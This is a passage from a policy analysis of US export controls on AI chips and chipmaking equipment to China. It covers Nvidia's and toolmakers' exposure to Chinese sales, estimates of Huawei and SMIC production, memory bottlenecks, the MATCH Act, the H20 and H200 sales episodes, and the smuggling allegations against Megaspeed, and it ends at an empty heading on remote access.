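Few companies have as much profit as Nvidia to protect their research spending when sales fall. AMD, its main American competitor in AI chips, reported about a quarter of its 2024 revenue from China and spent about a quarter of its total revenue on research. Much of its Chinese business is in ordinary computer processors, which the AI chip controls don't cover. But if both companies cut research in proportion to lost sales, each dollar of lost sales would reduce research spending more at AMD than at Nvidia, and AMD has less profit to draw on to avoid the cut.

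Toolmakers depend on China even more heavily. The three largest in the United States, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, each reported 30 to 34 percent of their sales from China in their 2025 financial years and spent 11 to 13 percent of revenue on research. After three years of controls, these companies had kept much of their business in China because factories there could still buy many tools for older kinds of chip. They had more left to lose than Nvidia if Washington restricted tools as tightly as Fedasiuk proposes.

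Schumacher's study doesn't show how well toolmakers have coped, because it gives one average for all the companies affected by the 2022 controls. That average could combine a sharp rise in research at chip designers with slow growth at toolmakers.

The timing of orders also differs. Toolmakers sell to factories, and factories outside China were investing cautiously when the first controls arrived. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on plant and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Chinese orders partly offset that drop, so banning them then would have cost toolmakers real revenue. By 2026, TSMC and the memory makers were expanding again, so toolmakers had other customers at a time when some in Congress wanted to cut off more of their Chinese ones.

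### Why scarcity changes the cost of a lost sale

Suppose Nvidia can have 100 chips made in a month. Chinese customers want 20 and everyone else wants 70. Without China, Nvidia sells 70 chips instead of 90 and loses the profit on 20. Now suppose everyone else wants 120. Nvidia sells all 100 whether or not it can sell to China, and a ban at most lowers the price slightly, because fewer buyers compete for the same chips.

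CNAS argued in May 2026 that the market had come to resemble the second case. AI companies had more often lacked electricity for their data centres in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 they lacked chips. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and its chief executive had said in late 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Use of its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, had risen from about 70 percent in early 2025 to around 100 percent. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although rental prices normally fall as better chips arrive.

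Memory was also in short supply. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and each generation of AI chips uses more of it. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

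CNAS argues that even an older chip such as the H200 competes with newer ones for HBM, advanced packaging and TSMC's wafers. In March 2026, when uncertainty over the rules was holding up H200 sales to China, Nvidia reportedly moved some of the TSMC capacity it had reserved for the H200 to Vera Rubin, its newest product, which American companies had already ordered. This fits Fedasiuk's claim that a chip sold to China means one fewer for another customer.

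Nvidia's accounts show that it could not redirect all of its H200 supply to other customers without loss. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, it took a charge of $0.4 billion for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It would not have needed to take this charge if other customers had wanted all of those chips at full price. Nvidia can use spare capacity for another product, but finished chips and orders for parts that fit only one chip are harder to redirect. This also explains the much larger charge for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. The H200 charge was small, at about 0.2 percent of the half-year's revenue.

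Despite the shortage, the controls may have reduced Nvidia's total chip sales in 2024 and much of 2025. Electricity was the main limit on American buyers then, but it was plentiful in China, where Nvidia could not ship its better chips. But other shortages overlapped with the electricity shortage. Packaging had limited the supply of AI chips in 2023. By November 2025, Nvidia's managers were describing shortages of memory and factory capacity as well as power, according to VectorShift's summary of their call with investors.

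### ITIF's best reply

ITIF can accept all these figures and still object that growth does not show what would have happened without the controls. On that November 2025 call, Huang estimated the Chinese market for Nvidia's data-centre products at roughly $50 billion a year. His estimate needs checking because Nvidia wants to sell in a market that is closed to it, but a simple calculation gives a similar figure. Nvidia's revenue outside China grew by 86 percent in the year to January 2026. If its Chinese revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $47 billion instead of $19.7 billion.

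The missing $27 billion in revenue is a serious loss for any company. Nvidia was spending 7 to 9 percent of its revenue on research, so the loss corresponds to $2 billion to $2.5 billion of research a year. This estimate assumes that Nvidia could have had the extra chips made without taking them from other customers, and that Chinese buyers would have wanted them as much as American buyers did. It also assumes that Nvidia would have spent the usual share of the money on research, though it was already paying out large sums that it apparently could not use.

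ITIF's reply is more persuasive about the future, because chip booms have always ended. CNAS, which wants to keep chips from China, describes how customers placed duplicate orders during the pandemic to be sure of getting enough chips. Manufacturers expanded to meet this inflated demand and then lost money. Repeated cycles like this reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. In the next slump, Chinese orders would again bring in extra revenue.

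Nvidia also increased its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026. If demand fell, it could have to take charges on some of these commitments, as it did for the H20. Access to China would give it another place to sell the chips.

Part of the present demand depends on Nvidia's own financial support. By July 2026 Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies as part of its effort to support customers and partners. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on data centres that OpenAI will lease. Nvidia said it provides this support partly because AI developers and smaller cloud companies want more computing than they can finance. Their orders could shrink quickly if lenders became more cautious, so today's shortage is a poor guide to what the Chinese market will be worth in five years.

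By then, the Chinese customers may have left permanently. A company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips would have to pay to switch back to Nvidia's. The New York Fed study supports this concern, since listed Chinese companies found domestic suppliers within three years. Few of them had the chance to return to American suppliers, and the study did not examine whether those that could did so.

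The loss of these customers is hard to blame on American controls alone. Schumacher points out that American companies may be losing market share in China because of the controls or because Beijing is building domestic supply chains anyway, and that nobody has yet separated the two causes. In 2026, Nvidia held American licences for more H200s than it could sell because the Chinese government restricted purchases, so more licences would not have recovered that lost revenue.

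## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

The loss of American chips hurts Chinese AI companies less if Chinese factories can make replacements. Outsiders cannot count those factories' output, so they estimate it from how many silicon wafers a factory can process, how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of the dies work. Then they check whether there is enough memory to turn the dies into finished chips. To compare the result with American output, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's performance. A different assumption at any step can make the estimate several times larger or smaller.

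### Printing fine circuits with older machines

In their April 2026 report for AEI, Fedasiuk and his colleague Julia Torres argue that China can print large numbers of advanced dies with the DUV machines it already owns.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for DUV. Immersion DUV machines sharpen the image by placing a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes all the world's EUV machines and about 90 percent of the immersion DUV machines.

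Chinese factories print finer features with immersion machines by exposing the same layer more than once, which is called multi-patterning. Suppose a layer needs lines 40 nanometres apart, but the machine can only print lines 80 nanometres apart. The factory prints every other line, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints the rest. An EUV machine could print all the lines in one exposure. Each extra exposure adds time and processing steps, and a slight misalignment can ruin the dies.

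SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres write that its 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. These figures come from a March 2025 article on the hardware site TechPowerUp, which projected the cost of a process SMIC was still developing. If the extra cost applies to a whole wafer and 70 percent of TSMC's dies work, then at a 20 percent yield each working die costs SMIC about five times what it costs TSMC. Few commercial foundries would accept that cost, but SMIC and Huawei have.

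### How much the machines could print

ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales, so Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that China acquired about 90. Most of these can print at least 275 wafers an hour. Each exposure of one wafer is called a pass. A machine running nonstop at that speed would make 2.4 million passes a year, and 90 machines could make about 216 million.

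A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a Chinese factory must repeat the finest dozen or so two to four times. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that this takes 1.5 to 2 times as many machine-hours per wafer as at TSMC. If that means 120 to 160 passes per wafer, all on immersion machines, the 90 machines could process 1.4 to 1.8 million wafers a year. Fedasiuk and Torres write of "several million", which is possible if simpler machines print the coarser layers.

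Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies. A wafer has room for roughly 80 dies of the size used in the Ascend 910C. If a fifth of them work, Huawei needs 100,000 wafers. Each wafer needs 160 passes through a lithography machine, so seven machines running without a break could print them all in a year. At half that pace, about 13 machines would be enough, and China owns several hundred.

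But a factory also needs machines for etching, depositing and inspecting each layer, so its lithography machines set only an upper limit on what it can make. SMIC's total capacity is much smaller. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at 45,000 wafers a month for 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started from 20,000. Even 20,000 is more than twice what Huawei's target requires.

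A ban on new machines would therefore do little to limit Chinese output in 2026. A ban on servicing could do more, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. But the spare capacity also gives China some protection against that. China could keep a few dozen machines working on AI dies by taking parts from the others, though it would then make fewer ordinary chips.

New machines matter more for China's longer-term plans. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC hopes to reach half a million wafers a month by 2030. At 120 to 160 passes per wafer, that would take 300 to 400 immersion machines running continuously. A ban on selling them to China could stop that expansion, even if it had no visible effect for several years.

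### Yield and the size of the die

Estimates of SMIC's yield differ widely. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites two reports that put the yield for Ascend chips at 5 and 20 percent, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell. IFP calculated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic wafers in 2025, after adjusting for quality. It then assumed yields of 12.5 percent for China and 60 percent for the United States, which increased the lead to 170 to 180 times. The lead would be about 110 times with a Chinese yield of 20 percent, and over 400 times with a yield of 5 percent.

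The yield also determines whether SMIC has capacity to spare. If only 5 percent of dies work, Huawei's 1.6 million dies would take 400,000 wafers instead of 100,000. That would be more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, even by Patel and colleagues' estimate.

Huawei can improve the yield by designing smaller dies, because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, found that Huawei did this with its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with two of about 665 in the Ascend 910C.

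Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those chips work, the same density of defects would leave 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same calculation, 18 percent of the 910C's dies and 35 percent of the 950's would work. A wafer also has room for more of the 950's smaller dies, roughly 140 instead of 80. It would therefore supply enough working dies for about 25 of the 950 chips, compared with 7 of the 910C chips. Each 950 is less powerful than a 910C, but a wafer of 950 dies would provide more than twice as much computing power.

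This helps explain why Huawei planned a weaker successor, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noticed. CFR thought the drop in performance might mean that SMIC was struggling to make advanced chips at scale. Epoch AI similarly attributes the drop to the 950's much greater dependence on SMIC, since many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. But the smaller die also lets Huawei make many more chips.

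### Memory

Fedasiuk and Torres cite Fedasiuk's February 2026 working paper, *China's Transition to Scalable Intelligence*, for the view that China faces bottlenecks in logic dies, memory and packaging. They consider logic the most consequential and the hardest to replicate, but most of the production estimates suggest memory is the tighter limit for now.

The 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected ChangXin (CXMT) to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million if it had enough memory for all the dies SMIC could make. They also pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

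Until then, Huawei had relied on foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced its HBM controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It matched each model with the memory Huawei could use for it:

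| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to Patel and colleagues' forecast. The two estimates differ mainly over what other memory Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for the leading models and for serving many users. Huawei uses it in the 950PR, which handles only the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text. This stage takes a lot of calculation but moves less data than writing the answer. These limited-purpose chips make up half of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI also calls its figure for smuggled memory highly speculative.

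HBM should become less scarce in China. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Using that forecast, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get domestically in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from about 3 times Huawei's to 9 times over the same period. Huawei would then be held back more by weaker chips, which it cannot improve much without better lithography. Fedasiuk and Torres's emphasis on logic therefore fits the end of the decade better than 2026.

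Packaging looks like the least serious of the three bottlenecks. Epoch AI considers it a relative strength for China, which has decades of experience assembling chips for foreign companies and can still import many of the tools. But Huawei plans larger packages with more dies and memory, and one bad connection can waste all the parts inside.

### Dies, chips and stockpiles

Some disagreements come from comparing different units. According to SemiWiki, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 910Cs would use 1.2 million of them. Mistaking the 1.6 million dies for finished chips would overstate Huawei's plans by a factor of two or more.

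Bloomberg's totals also included dies that Huawei already had in stock, according to the text reproduced by IEEE ComSoc. Huawei therefore plans to meet part of its target with these older dies. Fedasiuk and Torres compare the full 1.6 million dies with the number China's machines can print, so the machines may have even more spare capacity than this comparison suggests.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain too. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, while CSIS estimates about 2 million. Zafar writes in *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* that 2 million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs in principle, but only about 750,000 in practice.

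Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B. They expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Chips for both years would have required roughly 2 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC's 2.9 million. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. It warned that projections of Chinese production generally rest on models of factory capacity, not direct evidence of finished Chinese chips.

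### China's share of total output

IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 production and converted them into B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300s with the same processing performance. The estimates ranged from 40,000 to 146,000, or 1 to 4 percent of American production. IFP had two estimates for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall from 146,000 to 62,000 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg's figures implied a rise from 95,000 to 160,000. IFP concluded that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much as American companies.

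The American total is also an estimate. IFP divided Nvidia's expected revenue from AI chips by an average price, then scaled up the result using Nvidia's 63 percent share of TSMC's advanced packaging. For 2026, it assumed that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3 times. CFR and Epoch AI compared Huawei only with Nvidia, which makes Huawei's share look larger. The last column below converts their figures to a share of all American output, assuming, as IFP does, that Nvidia accounts for 63 percent of it.

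| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output | Share of American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, converted by IFP | 62,000 B300-equivalents | – | 0.9% |
| Bloomberg, converted by IFP | 160,000 B300-equivalents | – | 2.3% |
| CFR, median case | 1 million chips | about 2% | about 1.3% |
| CFR, aggressive case | 2 million chips | 4% | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips | just under 4% | about 2.4% |
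| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | about 0.5% | about 0.3% |

The chip counts differ by a factor of eight, but every estimate puts Huawei's output at 2.5 percent of American output or less. IFP cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that other Chinese companies together produced half as much as Huawei in 2025. If that ratio held in 2026, the estimates that include all sources of memory would put China's total at about 1.4 to 3.8 percent of American output. This is consistent with Miller's statement that China's capacity would stay below 5 percent of the West's.

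These estimates are not fully independent. Miller relied on IFP. David Feith repeated IFP's 1 to 2 percent to a Senate committee in June 2026 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). Fedasiuk and Torres give the same range for China's current share, citing an essay in *Time* in the notes to their AEI report. IFP and Epoch AI both used SemiAnalysis's forecasts of Chinese memory production. If SemiAnalysis misjudged CXMT's production, several of these estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

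IFP and Epoch AI also show how much the result depends on the measure used. AI chips can calculate with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Calculations with 4-bit numbers are less precise but faster, three times as fast on Nvidia's B300. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if developers used 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they used 4-bit numbers. IFP assumed that Huawei's chips could not calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the Ascend 950 can, so the higher figure probably overstates the lead.

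Huawei looks stronger when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data from memory. Bandwidth often matters more for running models than for training them. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship 1.4 percent as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, according to Epoch AI's figures.

### How good the chips are

CFR expected Nvidia's chips to perform seventeen times as well as Huawei's by 2027, and Huawei could hardly make up for that gap by producing more chips. CFR calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips as before, its total output in 2027 would be less than half of Nvidia's. The calculation depends on both companies' published plans and on CFR's assumption that Nvidia's production would grow by 50 percent a year.

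Epoch AI expected a similar gap in 2027. It argued that Huawei cannot easily catch up because SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. It expected TSMC to keep this lead through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking logic dies, but its first Ascend chip with this design is not due until 2030. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China's process for making logic chips three to five years behind TSMC's.

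But developers buy many chips at once, so a Chinese developer that could buy enough Ascends would be at much less of a disadvantage in running models than a comparison of single chips suggests. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many calculations as the Ascend 950. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does only about 3.4 times as many per dollar, and the two offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in one system.

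Software problems, however, reduce the performance of Huawei's chips in practice. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to CFR, though it has about 80 percent of the processing performance on paper. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. These problems may shrink as more Chinese developers use Huawei's software and report its faults. American controls encourage them to use it, which is one way the controls could strengthen Huawei, as ITIF fears.

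### AEI's proposals and the MATCH Act

Fedasiuk and Torres make three proposals:

- Control lithography machines according to what they can do. Regulators would set thresholds for measurable features such as how precisely a machine lines up one exposure with the next. Present rules depend more on the type of chip a buyer says it will make, so a factory can buy a machine for older chips and use it for advanced ones.
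- Apply a presumption of denial to advanced lithography machines for all of China, so that companies missing from the Entity List can no longer buy them.
- Stop ASML and other allied companies from servicing any machine in China above the thresholds, whoever owns it.

One of their examples does not support the first proposal. They write that SMIC has tested using a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips to make 7-nanometre ones, but the article they cite is about China's first homegrown immersion machine, which controls on ASML's sales would not cover. The example does show that China is trying to replace ASML.

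They want Washington to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan before resorting to the foreign direct product rule. The American parts that would bring ASML's machines under that rule include light sources made by its Californian subsidiary Cymer. But negotiations can give China time to stock up. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but the Netherlands did not extend its controls to the relevant DUV machines until September 2024. Chinese companies bought many machines in between.

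The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies to match US export controls. Its sponsors introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The original bill would have banned exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States applied its own rules to their companies, Tom's Hardware reported.

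Freifeld reported for Reuters that lawmakers removed many of the bill's restrictions before the committee vote, including countrywide limits on a type of etching tool. The revised bill still barred foreign companies from supplying those factories of SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC that already could not receive American tools. The Next Web described a ban on servicing, while Freifeld described a licence requirement, which would let officials approve some of the work.

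Including CXMT may matter as much as the limits on SMIC. According to IFP, the immersion machines that most Chinese buyers can still import can make advanced HBM as well as 7-nanometre logic dies. US restrictions on new machines could slow the growth in memory production that would otherwise ease Huawei's shortage. The effect might take time, because CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

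In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The text was still under negotiation in late November. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might not pass it that year.

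ASML would bear much of the cost. It sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. China's share had fallen to about 20 percent by 2026, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government opposes the bill because it wants to decide its own export controls, and members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government's position. Fedasiuk and Torres expect serious friction with the Netherlands and think China would probably retaliate, but they consider a Chinese breakthrough in chipmaking far worse.

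ASML also argues that a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. Huawei is trying to develop them. Patel and colleagues report that it has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them, and that its toolmaking company SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion. But ASML sold its first immersion machine in 2003, and it took until 2018 for TSMC to begin making 7-nanometre chips with much-improved versions. IFP cites an analyst who thinks China is unlikely to become a significant producer of immersion machines within ten years. If that is right, immersion machines meet ITIF's condition for controls on chipmaking equipment, which is that China cannot soon copy the product.

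## What happened when sales were stopped, allowed and refused

Since April 2025 the US government has stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, allowed them again, and then offered the much better H200. If Huawei can make only a few percent as many chips as American companies, Chinese developers should be eager to buy American ones whenever Washington allows it. The policy changes roughly test the claims that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology and that withholding them slows Chinese AI. The results fit neither claim neatly, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the chips Washington offered, while Chinese developers kept getting American computing power by other routes.

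Inside the administration, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, and his colleagues argued for keeping China dependent on American chips. According to The Washington Post's *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, they thought selling as many chips as possible would hold back Huawei by keeping Chinese customers "addicted". This can work only if Chinese customers buy the chips in large quantities, Huawei loses orders, and Beijing accepts both. By contrast, if withholding chips slows China, its developers should release models later or turn users away.

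### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and approved them again in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Four months is too short to show whether Chinese buyers would have changed suppliers for good.

MacKenzie, in *ARI to Congress*, cites a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had entered China in 2025 despite the controls. That minimum is a small fraction of what Nvidia had earned from Chinese customers in its previous financial year.

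We learn more from the reversal than from the ban. In *EMERGENCY POD* on 13 August, Schneider (2025) introduced a podcast discussion with Miller and Heim about why China was talking as if it did not want the H20. In mid-September, Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took the order as a sign that China had advanced far enough to stop relying on American chips. The production estimates for 2026 make that doubtful. A government may also refuse imports to guarantee customers for weak domestic manufacturers, and Huawei's customers were being asked to accept worse chips and less mature software.

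Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warned in August that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively. A month later, Beijing itself restricted the supply. American sales cannot relieve a shortage that the Chinese government is willing to impose on its own companies. Supporters of sales could reply that the April ban had just shown Beijing how suddenly Washington could cut off its supply. The order of events is consistent with that reply, but equally consistent with Scissors's view that Beijing would have favoured domestic chips anyway.

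Miller judged H20 sales by another standard. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, he wanted to discuss what China can do technologically, which he treated as a separate question from whether it grows richer. By that standard, Beijing's order achieved some of what Washington wanted from its export controls.

### Domestic chips for state-funded data centres

In November 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips (Castro 2026, *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*). The order reserved part of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, so Nvidia could no longer win those customers, however many chips Washington let it sell. The order did not cover private developers using their own money.

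The order followed the H20 ban and reversal but came before Trump offered the H200 in December, so it was not a response to that offer. Even an official with no interest in industrial policy might hesitate to build a public data centre around a supplier that a foreign government had cut off that spring. The order could therefore be a result of American unpredictability, as ITIF can argue, or of Chinese ambition, as Scissors can.

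### The H200 offer

The rule of January 2026 let companies apply for licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that China may receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers have bought for use in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to American customers, which puts the cap at 850,000. Including the MI325X, a comparable AMD chip, raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

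CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the allowance was more than twice China's expected output. The allowance would hardly grow, because American customers had moved on to newer chips. But CNAS called the rule a statement of current policy rather than a hard limit, since the administration could approve more sales at any time.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the 25 percent charge is an import tariff. The government can collect it because the rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test each shipment, which brings chips made in Taiwan into the country on their way to China. CNAS thinks the testing requirement may exist partly to allow the tariff.

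Exporters must also certify that military-linked or blacklisted organisations will not use the chips, and that the sale will not delay American orders. CNAS, which favours strong controls, thought these conditions were almost impossible to enforce. A Chinese cloud company would have to screen its own customers and report them to Washington, even when Chinese law required it to help the security services. Matt Pottinger, a senior White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

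Beijing responded within a day or so. Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report cited in South China Morning Post's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Officials also reportedly told technology companies not to buy H200s "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and research. CNAS pointed out that such informal instructions are easy to adjust. They preserved Beijing's bargaining power before a summit planned for April, kept orders flowing to Huawei, and let Beijing admit American chips if Chinese companies needed them badly. Lawfare described China as approving and throttling the imports at the same time.

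Few H200s reached China during the following months. In February, *The H200 Paradox* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post from a data-centre vendor, said the US State Department was blocking the shipment of 400,000 approved chips. A vendor's blog is weak evidence that Washington was delaying the first shipments. Shipments were still minimal in July, according to the head of BIS and Nvidia's accounts.

November's licence records list about 879,000 chips as approved but not shipped, which is close to CNAS's estimate of the whole allowance. Companies had apparently obtained permission for almost all the chips the rule was expected to allow, but had delivered very few of them.

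Large H200 sales did not happen, so the offer never tested whether they would make Chinese customers dependent. It did show that an American licence is not enough to produce large sales. ITIF had supported the sales partly for the revenue, but Nvidia could not earn it while Beijing kept the chips out. CNAS had feared that the sales would greatly increase China's computing power, but that had not happened either, for the same reason.

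### Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips

Castro distinguishes Beijing's long-term plan for a domestic chip industry from the immediate interests of Chinese technology companies, which want the best hardware available because they compete with each other and with American developers. He notes that many were strongly interested in the H200 while officials were discouraging them from buying it, and that they kept seeking Nvidia's most powerful processors in data centres abroad.

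Smuggling is further evidence of demand, because buyers take legal risks and give up the manufacturer's support to get the chips. Feith (2026) told senators in June that recent cases suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. The later estimate of 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips, or roughly a million, also supports this.

This demand supports part of the dependence argument. Chinese developers rely on American chips, and Beijing has not persuaded them to stop. But they wanted the chips just as much after years of restrictions, so their reliance probably comes more from the quality of the chips and software than from an uninterrupted supply. Such demand gives Washington leverage even if it allows no sales. The demand would fade once Huawei's chips became good enough, and selling Nvidia's chips would delay that only if Beijing let Nvidia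 take customers from Huawei.

The experience of Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, is some evidence for the other claim, that a shortage of chips slows China. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had surged and it lacked the computing power to serve more users. Fedasiuk and Singleton had described this kind of bottleneck in April. But American developers were also short of chips in 2026, so export controls explain only part of Moonshot's problem.

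K3 is also awkward for supporters of denial, because Moonshot managed to build it. The shortage showed much more in how many people could use the model than in Moonshot's ability to make it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that K3's release had packed a year's worth of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

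Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware. American authorities suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. According to Castro, Commerce Department officials who inspected a Malaysian site in 2024 reportedly found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, raising concern that it was meant for China. US intelligence agencies also reportedly suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China's Ministry of State Security and gathering information about Nvidia.

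These are allegations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it is cooperating with American inspections, and has hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory and its compliance with export controls. Castro knew of no evidence that anyone had compromised Nvidia's trade secrets or national security information.

Even if the diversion claims are true, Megaspeed would account for only part of the smuggling. At $35,000 per chip, $4.8 billion buys about 137,000 chips, while restricted buyers in China may have obtained about a million. Megaspeed's total would be lower if some of the money paid for servers and networking, and higher if the chips were cheaper models.

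Officials disagree about whether the government acted quickly enough. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments jointly say that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed's sites together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

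Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been slow to restrict Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. If so, the case supports Fedasiuk's warning that controls are weaker when the government treats them as part of a trade negotiation. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

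### The remote-access rule

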